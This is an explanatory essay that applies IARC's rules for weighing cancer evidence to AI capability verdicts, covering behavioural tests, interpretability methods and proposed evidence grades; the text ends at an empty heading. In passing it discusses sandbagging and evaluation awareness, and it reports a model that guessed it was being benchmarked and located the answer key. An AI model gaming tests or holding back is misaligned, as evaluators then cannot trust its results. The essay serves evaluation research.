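# Using IARC's Rules for Mechanistic Evidence to Weigh Interpretability Findings About AI Capabilities

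## Cancer hazards, AI capability verdicts and evidence from inside a model

Expert panels sometimes have to say whether something can cause harm before anyone has good direct evidence that it does. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has run such panels since the 1970s to judge whether chemicals, viruses, radiation, jobs and habits can cause cancer. The panels would most like to have large, careful studies of exposed people. For many agents, these studies don't exist or have conflicting results, so the panels also weigh animal experiments and evidence about what the agent does inside the body.

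AI developers now face a similar problem. Before a company releases a new model, it has to decide whether the model could, for instance, break into well-defended computer systems. Its main evidence comes from tests of the model's behaviour, and the results can be weak or conflicting. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside the model, which is called interpretability, and their findings sometimes bear on what the model can do. Nobody has settled how much these findings should count. IARC has spent decades working out how much mechanistic evidence should count when judging whether something can cause cancer, and it publishes its rules.

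IARC's newest verdict shows why those rules matter. On 4 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Cannabis smoking probably causes cancer, WHO research agency says* (2026), the agency announced that a working group of 20 experts from 10 countries had classified cannabis smoking as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The group graded the evidence from people, which linked cannabis smoking to testicular cancer, as limited. In IARC's vocabulary, this means that a causal reading is credible but that chance, bias or confounding (some other factor that goes along with the exposure) could still explain the link. The group also had strong evidence that cannabis smoke can trigger biological changes associated with cancer. Limited evidence from people alone generally leads to a weaker verdict, "possibly carcinogenic", but the evidence about mechanism raised it to "probably".

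### What IARC decides

IARC publishes its verdicts in a series, the Monographs. Each Monograph reviews the evidence on one agent, or on a few closely related ones, and ends in a classification. A separate Working Group of scientists writes each volume. The Preamble (IARC, 2019), last amended in January 2019, sets out the rules they follow. An agent can be any chemical, physical or biological entity, or a circumstance of exposure, such as working as a painter. The verdict applies only to the agent as the group has described it. The cannabis review, for example, covered joints, pipes and water pipes but not vapes, oils, extracts or synthetic cannabinoids.

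Working Groups sort the evidence into three streams and grade each stream before they combine them.

- **Cancer in humans.** These studies look for a link between exposure and cancer in actual populations. Pasqual, Kunzmann and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer*, describe some that bore on automotive gasoline and childhood leukaemia. In some, researchers asked parents about their past exposure. In others they measured how far the family's home was from a service station, which does not depend on anyone's memory.
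- **Cancer in experimental animals.** Researchers expose animals, typically rodents, to the agent over a long period and count the tumours against those in an unexposed control group.
- **Mechanistic evidence.** This is evidence about how an agent could cause cancer, as opposed to counts of cancers. A study showing that a chemical damages the DNA of human cells in a dish belongs here. Working Groups organise this evidence around ten key characteristics, properties that known human carcinogens often show, such as being genotoxic (damaging to genetic material) or suppressing the immune system.

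IARC's 2019 Preamble put mechanistic studies on a par with human and animal studies. *Evidential Proximity, Independence, and the evaluation of carcinogenicity* describes the earlier arrangement, in which human and animal studies fixed a preliminary classification and mechanistic studies could only make small adjustments to it. *Mapping assays to the key characteristics of carcinogens to support decision-making* (2025) links the change to the growing quantity and variety of mechanistic data. The change also met a practical need because, as IARC notes, human studies and lifetime animal experiments may be available for only a fraction of the agents that people encounter.

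A published table turns the three grades into one of four groups. The counts below come from IARC's online database as of July 2026, before the cannabis verdict.

| Group | Verdict | Agents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | 135 | Automotive gasoline |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans | 98 | Cannabis smoking (added December 2026) |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans | 329 | Human cytomegalovirus |
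| 3 | Not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans | 498 | Xylene, a solvent |

Group 3, "not classifiable", is the largest of the four groups, with nearly half of all the agents. IARC states that a place in Group 3 often means that an agent's potential to cause cancer is unknown and that research has significant gaps. It also states that the group is not a list of safe substances, which readers easily take it to be. When good studies of an agent point to no carcinogenic activity, the Working Group may add a sentence saying so, but a Group 3 classification usually doesn't imply this.

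### Hazard and risk

IARC's verdicts are about cancer hazards, which are agents capable of causing cancer. A cancer risk is the probability that cancer will occur, given some level of exposure to the hazard. Because of this distinction, IARC changed "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" in the title of the series to "identification of carcinogenic hazards" in 2019.

The groups therefore rank agents by how strong the evidence is, not by how dangerous the agents are. Gamma radiation and automotive gasoline are both in Group 1 because Working Groups found sufficient evidence that each causes cancer in humans. Their shared group doesn't show how the risk of filling a tank compares with that of a dose of radiation. "Probably" (Group 2A) signals stronger evidence than "possibly" (Group 2B), but neither word stands for a numerical probability, so Group 2A does not mean "more than 50% likely".

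IARC says it names hazards even where the risk looks low because low exposure may be very widespread and because exposure levels in many populations are unknown. Governments decide what to do about a hazard, and the Monographs contain no recommendations on regulation, but people still act on the verdicts. Reuters reported that shares in four cannabis companies fell by between 1 and 7 percent on an announcement that included no estimate of the likelihood of cancer at any level of use.

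### Capability thresholds

The AI counterpart of a hazard classification is a capability verdict, a finding on whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing at a specified level, called the capability threshold. Several developers write thresholds into their safety frameworks, which commit them to particular precautions once a model gains particular capabilities.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, first published such a framework in December 2023. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two capability levels that OpenAI now uses. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could create new pathways. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or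 not it plans a release.

In 2026 a model met the upper threshold, Critical, for the first time. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cybersecurity. It then reported that, based on test results and expert assessments of a new model, Astra, it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". After further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that Astra met the Critical threshold. This means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

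The final verdict rested on very direct evidence. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led testing, the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. A finding about its internals would have added little. Similarly, IARC's rules don't require the other two streams of evidence for Group 1 once the evidence from humans is sufficient. A further stream could matter at the earlier stage, when OpenAI could neither establish the capability nor rule it out.

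Like IARC's verdicts, capability verdicts are narrow. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra is High for AI self-improvement. Each threshold also has its own tests. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the two models, lists one set of evaluations for High biological capability and another for Critical.

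Like a hazard verdict, a capability verdict also doesn't settle how much risk there is. How much harm a capable model does depends on who can use it, what safeguards are in place and what else an attacker needs. The security company Irregular makes this distinction in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025), which divides the assessment into capability testing and threat modelling. Threat modelling works out what level of ability becomes worrying in a given scenario. If the worry is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks on its own, a model that can only write deceptive emails does not reach that level. A model that could also exploit flaws and move from machine to machine, even at a basic level, would be assessed very differently.

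The parallel is weaker in one respect, because IARC asks whether an agent can cause cancer at all, whereas a capability threshold specifies a level of ability. A model that finds one simple flaw in poorly protected software has shown some hacking ability but may still be far below Critical. Evidence that an ability exists therefore does not establish that it reaches the threshold, so the panel on an AI model also has to judge how strong the ability is.

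### What behavioural tests measure

A behavioural test gives the model tasks and scores what it does. Irregular describes one way to turn those scores into a capability level. Testers sort the tasks by difficulty, run each several times, and plot the success rate against difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100%, falls over a middle range of difficulty, and ends near zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate the testers chose in advance, such as 10%.

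The choice of cut-off can change the level assigned to a model. Suppose a model succeeds on 98% of attempts at difficulty 1, 90% at difficulty 2, 55% at difficulty 3, 12% at difficulty 4 and none at difficulty 5. The same results put its level just above 4 with a cut-off of 10% and just above 3 with a cut-off of 50%. The lower cut-off is probably more informative when an attacker can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once.

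Testers can seldom score exactly the ability they want to know about. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies that includes the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It tells evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the ability of interest directly, is only conceptually related to it, or predicts some later outcome. It also warns that automatic grading creates pressure to test whatever a machine can easily score. A multiple-choice quiz on virology, for example, is easy to mark, but evaluators would have to infer laboratory competence from a good score.

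Three more terms describe what can come between a model's ability and its score.

- **Elicitation** is the effort that testers make to get a model's best performance, for example by rewording the instructions or letting the model reason for longer.
- **Sandbagging** is a model's deliberate underperformance on a test.
- **Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.

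A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to bring it out, or that the model held back. The score is the same in each case, which is the main reason to want another kind of evidence.

### Looking inside a model

A large language model is a very long calculation. Its **weights** are the numbers set during training, often hundreds of billions of them, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. Its **activations** are the intermediate results for a particular input, so they differ from one sentence to the next. Anyone with full access to a model can record both. Interpreting them is harder, because no engineer decided what each number should stand for. Interpretability researchers have developed several tools for this, and a harmless ability, handling French, can illustrate most of them.

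A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher records the activations while the model processes a thousand sentences, half in French and half in English, and fits a formula that separates the two languages. The formula can then classify a new sentence as French or English from its activations.

To use a probe, a researcher has to know beforehand what to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** is a separately trained network that instead splits the model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. The researcher then reads the passages on which a given feature is active and tries to name it. One feature might be active on French text, another on passages about bridges, and a third on computer code that contains a mistake.

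**Steering** means changing a model's activations while it runs. For example, a researcher who has found a pattern that seems to represent French can add it to the activations while the model answers an English question, then check whether the answer is in French.

Steering is one kind of **causal intervention**, which means changing part of a model's internal state to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Another kind copies activations from one run into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and replaces some of its activations with those recorded on "The capital of Italy is". If the model then outputs "Rome", the replaced activations carried information about the country. Researchers can also delete a component, which is called ablation, and see which abilities the model loses.

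**Internal evidence** is any finding from a model's weights or activations, regardless of method. It plays roughly the same role in a capability verdict as mechanistic evidence does in a cancer verdict, because it concerns how a model could do the dangerous thing rather than how often it did.

In IARC's system, mechanistic evidence can strengthen or weaken the case that an agent causes cancer. It raised cannabis smoking above "possibly carcinogenic". But when a Working Group has strong evidence that tumours in animals arise through a mechanism that does not operate in humans, it discounts those tumours. Evidence from inside a model could plausibly shift an AI capability verdict in either direction too. A model might fail a hacking test while its activations suggest that it recognised the test and held back. Another might pass but show internal signs that it was recalling published solutions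 from its training. IARC's rules do not directly cover either case, and there appears to be no published proposal for applying its table to AI. The AI version constructed here follows the table's logic and has no track record.

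## How IARC combines the three streams

In each Working Group, separate subgroups grade the studies of cancer in people, the animal experiments and the mechanistic evidence. The whole group then agrees on the grades and looks up the verdict in the table in IARC's *Preamble* (2019). Most of the scientific judgement goes into the grades, and the table generally allows only one verdict for a given set of them.

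### Grades for human and animal evidence

IARC has four grades for studies of cancer in humans.

- **Sufficient evidence** means that the studies establish a causal link. People with more exposure have more cancer, and the Working Group can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence.
- **Limited evidence**, the grade for cannabis smoking, means that the group cannot rule out those other explanations.
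- **Inadequate evidence** means that the group can draw no conclusion either way, because studies are missing, poor, too imprecise or inconsistent.
- **Evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity** means that several high-quality studies, covering the full range of exposures that people encounter, agree in finding no positive association. The conclusion holds only for the cancers, populations and exposures in those studies.

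The group grades the evidence for each type of cancer separately, and only the highest grade enters the table. For automotive gasoline, Pasqual and colleagues report sufficient evidence for bladder cancer and one form of adult leukaemia, but only limited evidence for childhood leukaemia. Gasoline is in Group 1 because of the adult cancers, despite the weaker evidence for childhood leukaemia.

IARC can grade human evidence "inadequate" either because the available studies are inconclusive or because there are no informative studies. In March 2026 a Working Group evaluated three industrial chemicals, and *Carcinogenicity of tris(chloropropyl) phosphate, butyraldehyde, and cumyl hydroperoxide* (Lachenmeier, Arrandale and colleagues, 2026) summarises its findings. For tris(chloropropyl) phosphate (TCPP), a flame retardant in furniture foam and building insulation, the group had six studies that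 compared people with and without cancer, mostly thyroid cancer. Researchers had measured TCPP or its breakdown products in blood, urine, household dust or wristbands. The findings were inconsistent, and the group had concerns about the design of the studies and the accuracy of the exposure measurements. For the other two chemicals, it had no informative human studies. The group graded the human evidence "inadequate" for all three.

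The grades for animal experiments have the same four names. For sufficient evidence, the agent normally has to increase malignant tumours, or an appropriate combination of malignant and benign ones, in at least two species or in at least two independent studies of one species. One well-conducted study can also be enough if the increase appears in both sexes. In exceptional cases, a Working Group can accept a single study in one sex if the tumours are unusual for their number, site, type or early onset.

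Animal evidence is limited when it suggests an effect but falls short of this standard. For example, the evidence may come from a single experiment, the agent may produce only benign tumours, or the evidence may come only from initiation–promotion studies, in which one treatment starts the process that leads to a tumour and another drives it forward. Animal evidence is inadequate when there are no data or the studies have major flaws. To classify evidence as suggesting lack of carcinogenicity, IARC requires well-conducted negative studies in both sexes of at least two species.

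The only one of these distinctions that affects the verdict is whether the animal evidence is sufficient. The panel that recommended the current rules therefore considered reducing the four grades to "sufficient" and "less than sufficient", according to IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019). It kept all four because they give readers a fuller account of the evidence.

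### Grades for mechanistic evidence

Mechanistic evidence can be strong, limited or inadequate.

Mechanistic evidence is **strong** when results from several different experimental systems agree and the findings as a whole are coherent. This typically takes a substantial number of studies, covering a range of relevant effects, in one or more species of mammal. Experiments that block the suspected mechanism add support if the tumours also diminish. They are similar to causal interventions on an AI model. Predictions from a chemical's structure, tests on non-human mammalian cells in a dish and experiments on fish or flies can corroborate a finding, but they usually aren't enough for a strong rating by themselves. IARC makes an exception when many different test systems in different species give consistent results.

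IARC calls mechanistic evidence **limited** when it is suggestive but, for example, the studies cover too narrow a range of experiments or similar studies disagree for no known reason. It calls the evidence **inadequate** when there are few data, when there are serious doubts about the studies, or when the results are negative.

Working Groups give more weight to studies of people and human tissue than to studies of other test systems, and more to studies of repeated or long-term doses than to those of a single dose. For work on cells in a dish, they can check whether the researchers ran enough replicates, chose sensible concentrations and included positive and negative controls. Large automated screening programmes count only as additional support, because they were designed to choose which chemicals deserve further testing rather than to establish that a particular chemical is a hazard.

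"Strong" describes the evidence, not the potency of the agent. It also has to be strong evidence for some particular conclusion. IARC allows three, which the Preamble labels (a), (b) and (c):

- **(a) Class membership.** The agent belongs, by its mechanism, to a class with at least one member already in Group 1 or Group 2A. Similar chemical structure can support this, but so can similar biological activity in chemicals that don't look alike.
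- **(b) Key characteristics.** The agent shows one or more of the ten characteristics. The Working Group also records where the strong evidence comes from: (1) people exposed to the agent, (2) human cells or tissues, or (3) experimental systems, such as rodents.
- **(c) A mechanism that does not operate in humans.** The group discounts tumours that arise in animals by such a route. This conclusion typically isn't available when there is strong evidence that the agent has key characteristics.

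"Human cells" has a fairly strict meaning. It covers primary cells, taken directly from human tissue, and in some cases laboratory systems with a human component, such as a human receptor. Cells from long-established laboratory lines seem to count for less, even if they originally came from a person. For example, TCPP increased inflammatory signals in human cell lines, but Lachenmeier and colleagues list that result under experimental systems.

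IARC sets no minimum number of key characteristics. It classified ethylene oxide as it did, for instance, largely because the chemical is genotoxic. But IARC urges caution about oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage to cells, because substances that don't cause cancer can produce it too. Working Groups therefore look for it in combination with other characteristics.

### The table

IARC's table lists combinations of grades under each verdict. The table below uses the same logic, but each row fixes the human and animal evidence, and the columns show how the verdict changes with the mechanistic evidence.

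| Human and animal evidence | No strong mechanistic evidence | Key characteristics in experimental systems | Key characteristics in human cells or tissues | Key characteristics in exposed humans | Class membership | Animal mechanism does not operate in humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sufficient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human limited, animal sufficient | 2A | 2A | 2A | 1 | 2A | 2B |
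| Human limited, animal less than sufficient | 2B | 2A | 2A | 2A | 2A | – |
| Human inadequate, animal sufficient | 2B | 2B | 2A | 1 | 2A | 3 |
| Human inadequate, animal less than sufficient | 3 | 2B | 2B | 2B | 2A | – |

The dashes mark cases where there is nothing to discount, because the animal evidence was not sufficient to begin with.

Most of the table follows from one rule. Three findings count towards Group 2: limited evidence of cancer in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong evidence of key characteristics. An agent with one of these generally goes into Group 2B, and an agent with two generally goes into Group 2A if at least one of the two comes from exposed people or from human cells or tissues.

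A Working Group may also place an agent in Group 1, carcinogenic to humans, without sufficient evidence of cancer in humans. To do so, it needs clear evidence that the agent causes cancer in animals and strong evidence of key characteristics in people exposed to it. IARC writes that Group 1 "applies whenever" the human cancer evidence is sufficient, but only that it "may apply" on this combination of animal and mechanistic evidence.

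The discount in the last column applies to particular tumours, not to the agent as a whole. Suppose a chemical causes both kidney and liver tumours in rats, and there is strong evidence that only the kidney tumours arise in a way that cannot happen in humans. The group sets the kidney tumours aside and considers whether the liver tumours would be sufficient evidence on their own. It gives the lower verdict only if they would not be.

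### Six chemicals from 2026

IARC evaluated six chemicals in March and June 2026. The human evidence was inadequate for all six, so the verdicts depended on the animal and mechanistic streams, which makes these chemicals a convenient test of what each stream contributes. The grades below come from IARC's question-and-answer documents on the March meeting (IARC, 2026) and the June meeting (IARC, 2026). The last column, which is not IARC's, shows the verdict that the table would give without strong mechanistic evidence.

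| Chemical | Animal evidence | Strong evidence of key characteristics in | Verdict | Verdict without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCPP | Sufficient | Human primary cells and experimental systems | 2A | 2B |
| Butyraldehyde | Sufficient | Experimental systems | 2B | 2B |
| Cumyl hydroperoxide | Limited | Human primary cells and experimental systems | 2B | 3 |
| Butyl benzyl phthalate | Sufficient | Experimental systems | 2B | 2B |
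| Dibutyl phthalate | Limited | Experimental systems | 2B | 3 |
| Diisononyl phthalate | Sufficient | Experimental systems | 2B | 2B |

For classification under the table, TCPP and butyraldehyde differ only in where the strong mechanistic evidence came from. Butyraldehyde, an industrial chemical also used as a food flavouring, increased cancers of the nasal cavity in rats of both sexes that inhaled it for two years. TCPP caused liver cancers in mice of both sexes and in male rats, and uterine cancers in female rats. Results in two species are stronger evidence than results in one, but both chemicals met the standard for sufficient evidence, and classification under the table doesn't depend on how far the evidence exceeds that standard.

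The difference between them was in the mechanistic results. In human blood cells and in cells from the lining of umbilical veins, TCPP broke DNA strands and increased the number of micronuclei, small stray packets of genetic material that indicate chromosome damage. It also increased reactive oxygen molecules in human primary cells. The Working Group judged this strong evidence in human cells that TCPP is genotoxic and induces oxidative stress. It placed TCPP in Group 2A based on this evidence and the animal tumours.

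For butyraldehyde, the strong evidence came from rodents. Within two weeks of first exposure, the chemical inflamed the nasal cavities of rats and made the tissue there overgrow. It also blocked the channels through which neighbouring human primary cells communicate, but the group treated this as support for the rodent findings and did not grade the human-cell evidence as strong. Butyraldehyde therefore stayed in Group 2B. A few results in human cells are not enough for Group 2A if the case for key characteristics rests mainly on animals.

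Cumyl hydroperoxide, an industrial catalyst and curing agent, had strong evidence in human primary cells for the same two key characteristics as TCPP, but only limited evidence of cancer in animals. It damaged DNA and produced micronuclei in human lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. Researchers had found an increase in tumours only in female mice, in two initiation–promotion studies. IARC therefore classified it in Group 2B. TCPP needed both the animal tumours and the human-cell evidence to reach Group 2A, and neither butyraldehyde nor cumyl hydroperoxide had both.

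Dibutyl phthalate, which makes plastics flexible, reached Group 2B on even weaker evidence. The animal evidence was limited because, in a study of rats, both sexes developed only benign tumours. The Working Group found strong evidence of five key characteristics, including chronic inflammation and oxidative stress, but all of it came from experimental systems. Without this evidence, dibutyl phthalate would have been "not classifiable". Cumyl hydroperoxide was placed in the same Group, although its mechanistic evidence was closer to humans. When a classification rests only on mechanistic evidence of key characteristics, the source of that evidence doesn't affect the Group.

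For butyraldehyde and the other two phthalates, IARC describes the agent as reaching Group 2B "in two ways". Either the animal tumours or the mechanistic evidence would have been enough, so if a later Working Group came to doubt one, the other would keep the chemical in Group 2B. But having both didn't move any of the three up to 2A, because neither line of evidence came from humans or human cells. Diisononyl phthalate had strong evidence for just one key characteristic, interference with receptors, and received the same classification as dibutyl phthalate, which had strong evidence for five.

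Overall, mechanistic evidence changed the verdict for three of the six chemicals, each time by one group.

### The 2019 revision

IARC used mechanistic evidence for decades before it adopted the current rules, but Working Groups usually considered it only after combining the human and animal grades. They now consider all three streams in a single step, as Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019) explain in *The IARC Monographs*.

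Changing the order of the three streams would not by itself change any verdicts, because a table with three inputs gives the same answer whichever one comes first. The more important changes were to what Working Groups had to establish about mechanism and to which group each combination of evidence led to.

Under the previous rules, which dated from 2006 and appear in IARC's *Preamble* (2015), a Working Group assessed how strongly the evidence tied an observed carcinogenic effect to a particular mechanism. It then judged whether that mechanism was likely to operate in humans. The group started from an effect already seen, usually tumours in animals, and tried to explain it. Since 2019 the main task has been to decide whether the agent shows key characteristics. A group can do that without working out every step between exposure and cancer, even if the agent has never produced a tumour in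 any experiment.

Comparing the two sets of criteria shows that some agents gained a route to a higher group and others lost one.

- **Limited human evidence with strong mechanistic evidence** now generally leads to Group 2A, even if the animal evidence is weak. This combination was not among the earlier criteria for 2A. It is the one that IARC gave for cannabis smoking in December 2026.
- **Limited human evidence alone** could exceptionally lead to Group 2A before 2019. It now leads to 2B.
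- **Sufficient animal evidence with inadequate human evidence** could lead to Group 2A if the group had strong evidence that the mechanism also operates in humans. The current rules require strong evidence from human cells or tissues, which is more specific.
- **Strong mechanistic evidence alone** could already lead to Group 2B. It is now one of the standard routes there.
- **Sufficient animal evidence with strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people** led to Group 1 only "exceptionally". That word has gone.

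The revision partly wrote down what Working Groups already did. In its statement announcing the new rules, IARC (2019) described the revision as both formalising and advancing existing practices. Not every verdict since 2019 that relied on mechanism can therefore be credited to the new table.

IARC made the change partly because human and animal studies were scarce. The Advisory Group noted that laboratories were running fewer conventional animal cancer studies, and that newer agents may have no useful human studies because cancer can take years to appear after exposure.

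The revision also reduced the number of groups from five to four by merging Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans", into Group 3. Samet and colleagues explain that a definitive finding of no hazard would require studies that adequately covered every susceptible population, exposure circumstance and type of cancer, which is nearly impossible in practice. The Advisory Group also considered merging Groups 2A and 2B, because some people found the distinction unclear. It decided that the two groups represented distinctly different strengths of evidence, and made the boundary between them clearer instead.

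Older verdicts stand until IARC re-evaluates the agent. Some agents are in Group 2A on limited human evidence alone, which would no longer be enough. Two agents in the same group may therefore have met different standards.

### Limits on mechanistic evidence

Key characteristics alone can take an agent only as far as Group 2B, even when the strong evidence comes from exposed people. Suppose many studies found DNA damage in workers who handled a chemical, but nobody had done an informative study of cancer in either people or animals. The table would put the chemical in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic". This seems reasonable to me, because some substances have a property that carcinogens often have but don't cause cancer.

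Class membership can take an agent further, to Group 2A ("probably carcinogenic to humans"), without any tumour data on the agent itself, because the evidence comes from another member of the class. At least one other member must be in Group 1 or Group 2A, and the Working Group must have strong evidence that the new agent belongs to the class by mechanism. Class membership alone cannot place an agent in Group 1, even if its closest relative is a proven human carcinogen.

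Sufficient evidence of cancer in humans puts an agent in Group 1, regardless of the mechanistic evidence. Even proof that rats develop tumours through a mechanism that humans lack would not count against good studies of people.

Limited evidence of cancer in humans is enough by itself to put an agent in Group 2B, but limited animal evidence and limited mechanistic evidence never change the classification, even together. For example, an agent with inadequate human evidence, limited animal evidence and limited mechanistic evidence goes into Group 3, although two of the three streams point towards a hazard.

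A close call between limited and strong mechanistic evidence can decide an agent's classification. Had the Working Group graded the mechanistic evidence on cumyl hydroperoxide as limited, the chemical would have been "not classifiable" instead of "possibly carcinogenic", even though the experiments were the same. The sharp boundary does prevent weak or ambiguous mechanistic studies from raising an agent's classification, however many there are.

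### Departures from the table

IARC accepts that its framework may not cover every factor that matters in a particular case. After considering all the relevant findings, a Working Group may therefore "exceptionally" place an agent in a different group from the one that a strict application of the table would give, but it must then clearly explain why. The clause doesn't specify a direction, so the Working Group can move an agent up or down.

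The 2006 rules had a looser version, which allowed a Working Group to choose a higher or lower category than a strict reading would indicate. They didn't describe this as exceptional, and the clause itself didn't require a rationale. The current version still allows departures but makes them easier for outsiders to notice and question.

None of the six chemicals from 2026 needed the clause, because each verdict follows directly from the grades. Experts used their judgement earlier, for example when they decided that the human-cell evidence was strong for TCPP but only supportive for butyraldehyde. IARC does not try to replace that judgement with a formula. Samet and colleagues report that the Advisory Group recommended against requiring any particular checklist or scoring system for the human studies, and instead asked Working Groups to explain their reasoning.

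## Sorting AI evidence into streams and grading the behavioural tests

To apply IARC's table to an AI model, a panel must first sort its evidence into streams. IARC gives most weight to studies of cancer in people because they measure the outcome itself, in the species the verdict is about. For a capability verdict, the nearest equivalent is observing the assessed model do the dangerous task. Benchmarks are more like animal experiments, because the panel must infer from them what the model would do on the real task.

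| IARC stream | AI stream | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer in humans | Direct behavioural evidence | Realistic tasks from start to finish, studies of how much a model helps people, confirmed incidents |
| Cancer in experimental animals | Proxy behavioural evidence | Benchmarks, simplified tasks, results from related models |
| Mechanistic evidence | Internal evidence | Findings from weights or activations |

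Some evaluations contain both direct and proxy evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports tests of an Anthropic model that selected organisations were given access to in April 2026. The model did better than earlier ones in capture-the-flag challenges, where it has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". It also did significantly better in simulated multi-step attacks, where it has to work its way through a whole network alone. If the worry is attacks on company networks, the challenges are proxy evidence and the simulations are close to direct evidence.

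Studies of how much a model helps people, usually called human uplift studies, compare people who have the model with people who have only the usual resources, such as internet search. Incidents are direct evidence once somebody has established what happened. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, independently investigated how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

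The same test can belong to different streams depending on the verdict being considered. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and human evaluators compare their work with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects. This result is direct evidence about freelance design and data analysis, but only proxy evidence about whether the model could automate AI research.

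### Counterparts for strong mechanistic evidence

Each of IARC's categories of strong mechanistic evidence has a possible AI counterpart. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| IARC category | AI counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) Key characteristics in exposed humans | Internals of the assessed model during a realistic task | Activations that researchers record while the model attacks a simulated company network |
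| (b)(2) Key characteristics in human cells or tissues | Internals of the assessed model on isolated inputs | Activations on short pieces of code, with and without a flaw |
| (b)(3) Key characteristics in experimental systems | Internals of a different or smaller model | The same experiment on a model with public weights |
| (a) Class membership | Descent from a model already over the threshold | A further-trained copy of a model with a Critical rating |
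| (c) Animal mechanism does not operate in humans | Test success through a process that would not work outside the test | A model that passes by finding the answer key |

Most outside research will fall under (b)(3), because developers seldom let outsiders examine the weights of their most capable models. Such research has a limited effect on a verdict. When direct evidence is inadequate and proxy evidence is sufficient, the table gives the equivalent of Group 2B with or without findings from another model, but strong findings from the assessed model itself would raise the verdict.

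To match IARC's standard for class membership, a panel would need strong evidence that the new model started from the weights of a model over the threshold and that later training did not remove the relevant ability. A shared name would not be enough, since models with the same name can have different ratings, as GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do for AI self-improvement.

A case from March 2026 illustrates (c). *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recounts Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, and located the answer key. This shortcut works only where there is an answer key. Testers can disqualify a result when the model's text and actions reveal a shortcut, so internal evidence is more useful when they don't, as may happen with memorised answers.

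### Where the mapping strains

IARC's human studies mostly observe exposures that happened anyway, because researchers can't deliberately expose people to a suspected carcinogen. AI testers can run the assessed model on the same task hundreds of times and change one condition at a time, so they should have much less trouble with confounding. When direct evidence is missing, it is usually because the test would be too expensive or dangerous. For example, a realistic test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would itself be hazardous.

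But unlike a rat's tumours, an AI model's score might depend on whether the model detects that it is being tested.

The two behavioural streams are also less independent than IARC's human and animal streams. Direct and proxy evidence often come from the same model, and sometimes from the same testers using the same software. If the model holds back, or the software limits its performance, both streams will show low scores for the same reason. A panel shouldn't treat the second set of low scores as independent confirmation of the first.

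### Grades for behavioural evidence

A panel assessing an AI model has to rule out a different set of explanations from IARC's chance, bias and confounding. A model may pass a test without having the capability, through luck, cheating or help from a person or another model. It may also fail despite having the capability, because elicitation was weak, safeguards blocked the answer, or the model sandbagged. The four grades for direct evidence could then read as follows.

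- **Sufficient evidence.** The model has done the dangerous task, or something very close to it, at the level of the threshold. The panel can rule out luck, cheating and outside help with reasonable confidence.
- **Limited evidence.** The results point to the capability, but one of those explanations remains credible, or the successes fall somewhat short of the threshold.
- **Inadequate evidence.** The panel can draw no conclusion either way. There may be no realistic tests, or the model may have failed tests in which nobody tried hard to get its best performance.
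- **Evidence suggesting absence.** Several realistic tests, covering the ways in which the model could do the harm, agree that it falls short. The testers made a strong effort at elicitation, removed the safeguards and checked for sandbagging. The conclusion holds only for the tools, time and number of attempts that they allowed.

Poor elicitation therefore weakens the evidence from a failed test much more than from a successful one. If a model breaks into a realistic network, badly written instructions do little to weaken the evidence that it can.

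The number of attempts matters for the same reason. Suppose a model would succeed on 10% of independent attempts at a task. The probability that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The probability of failing every time drops below 5% only at 29 attempts. If an attacker can try many times, ten failures are weak evidence that the model is safe.

For proxy evidence, the panel mainly has to decide whether to grade it as sufficient. That grade would require success on at least two independently built tests, the natural counterpart of IARC's two species or two independent studies. The panel should decide in advance what score would indicate the capability, and experts should be able to explain why. Success on one test, or only by a related model, would be limited evidence. A test whose answers have leaked into training data would provide inadequate evidence.

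Proxy tests may be better at ruling out a capability than at establishing it, because they are often easier than the real task. A model that fails the proxy, even with strong elicitation, is unlikely to manage the real task.

### Elicitation effort

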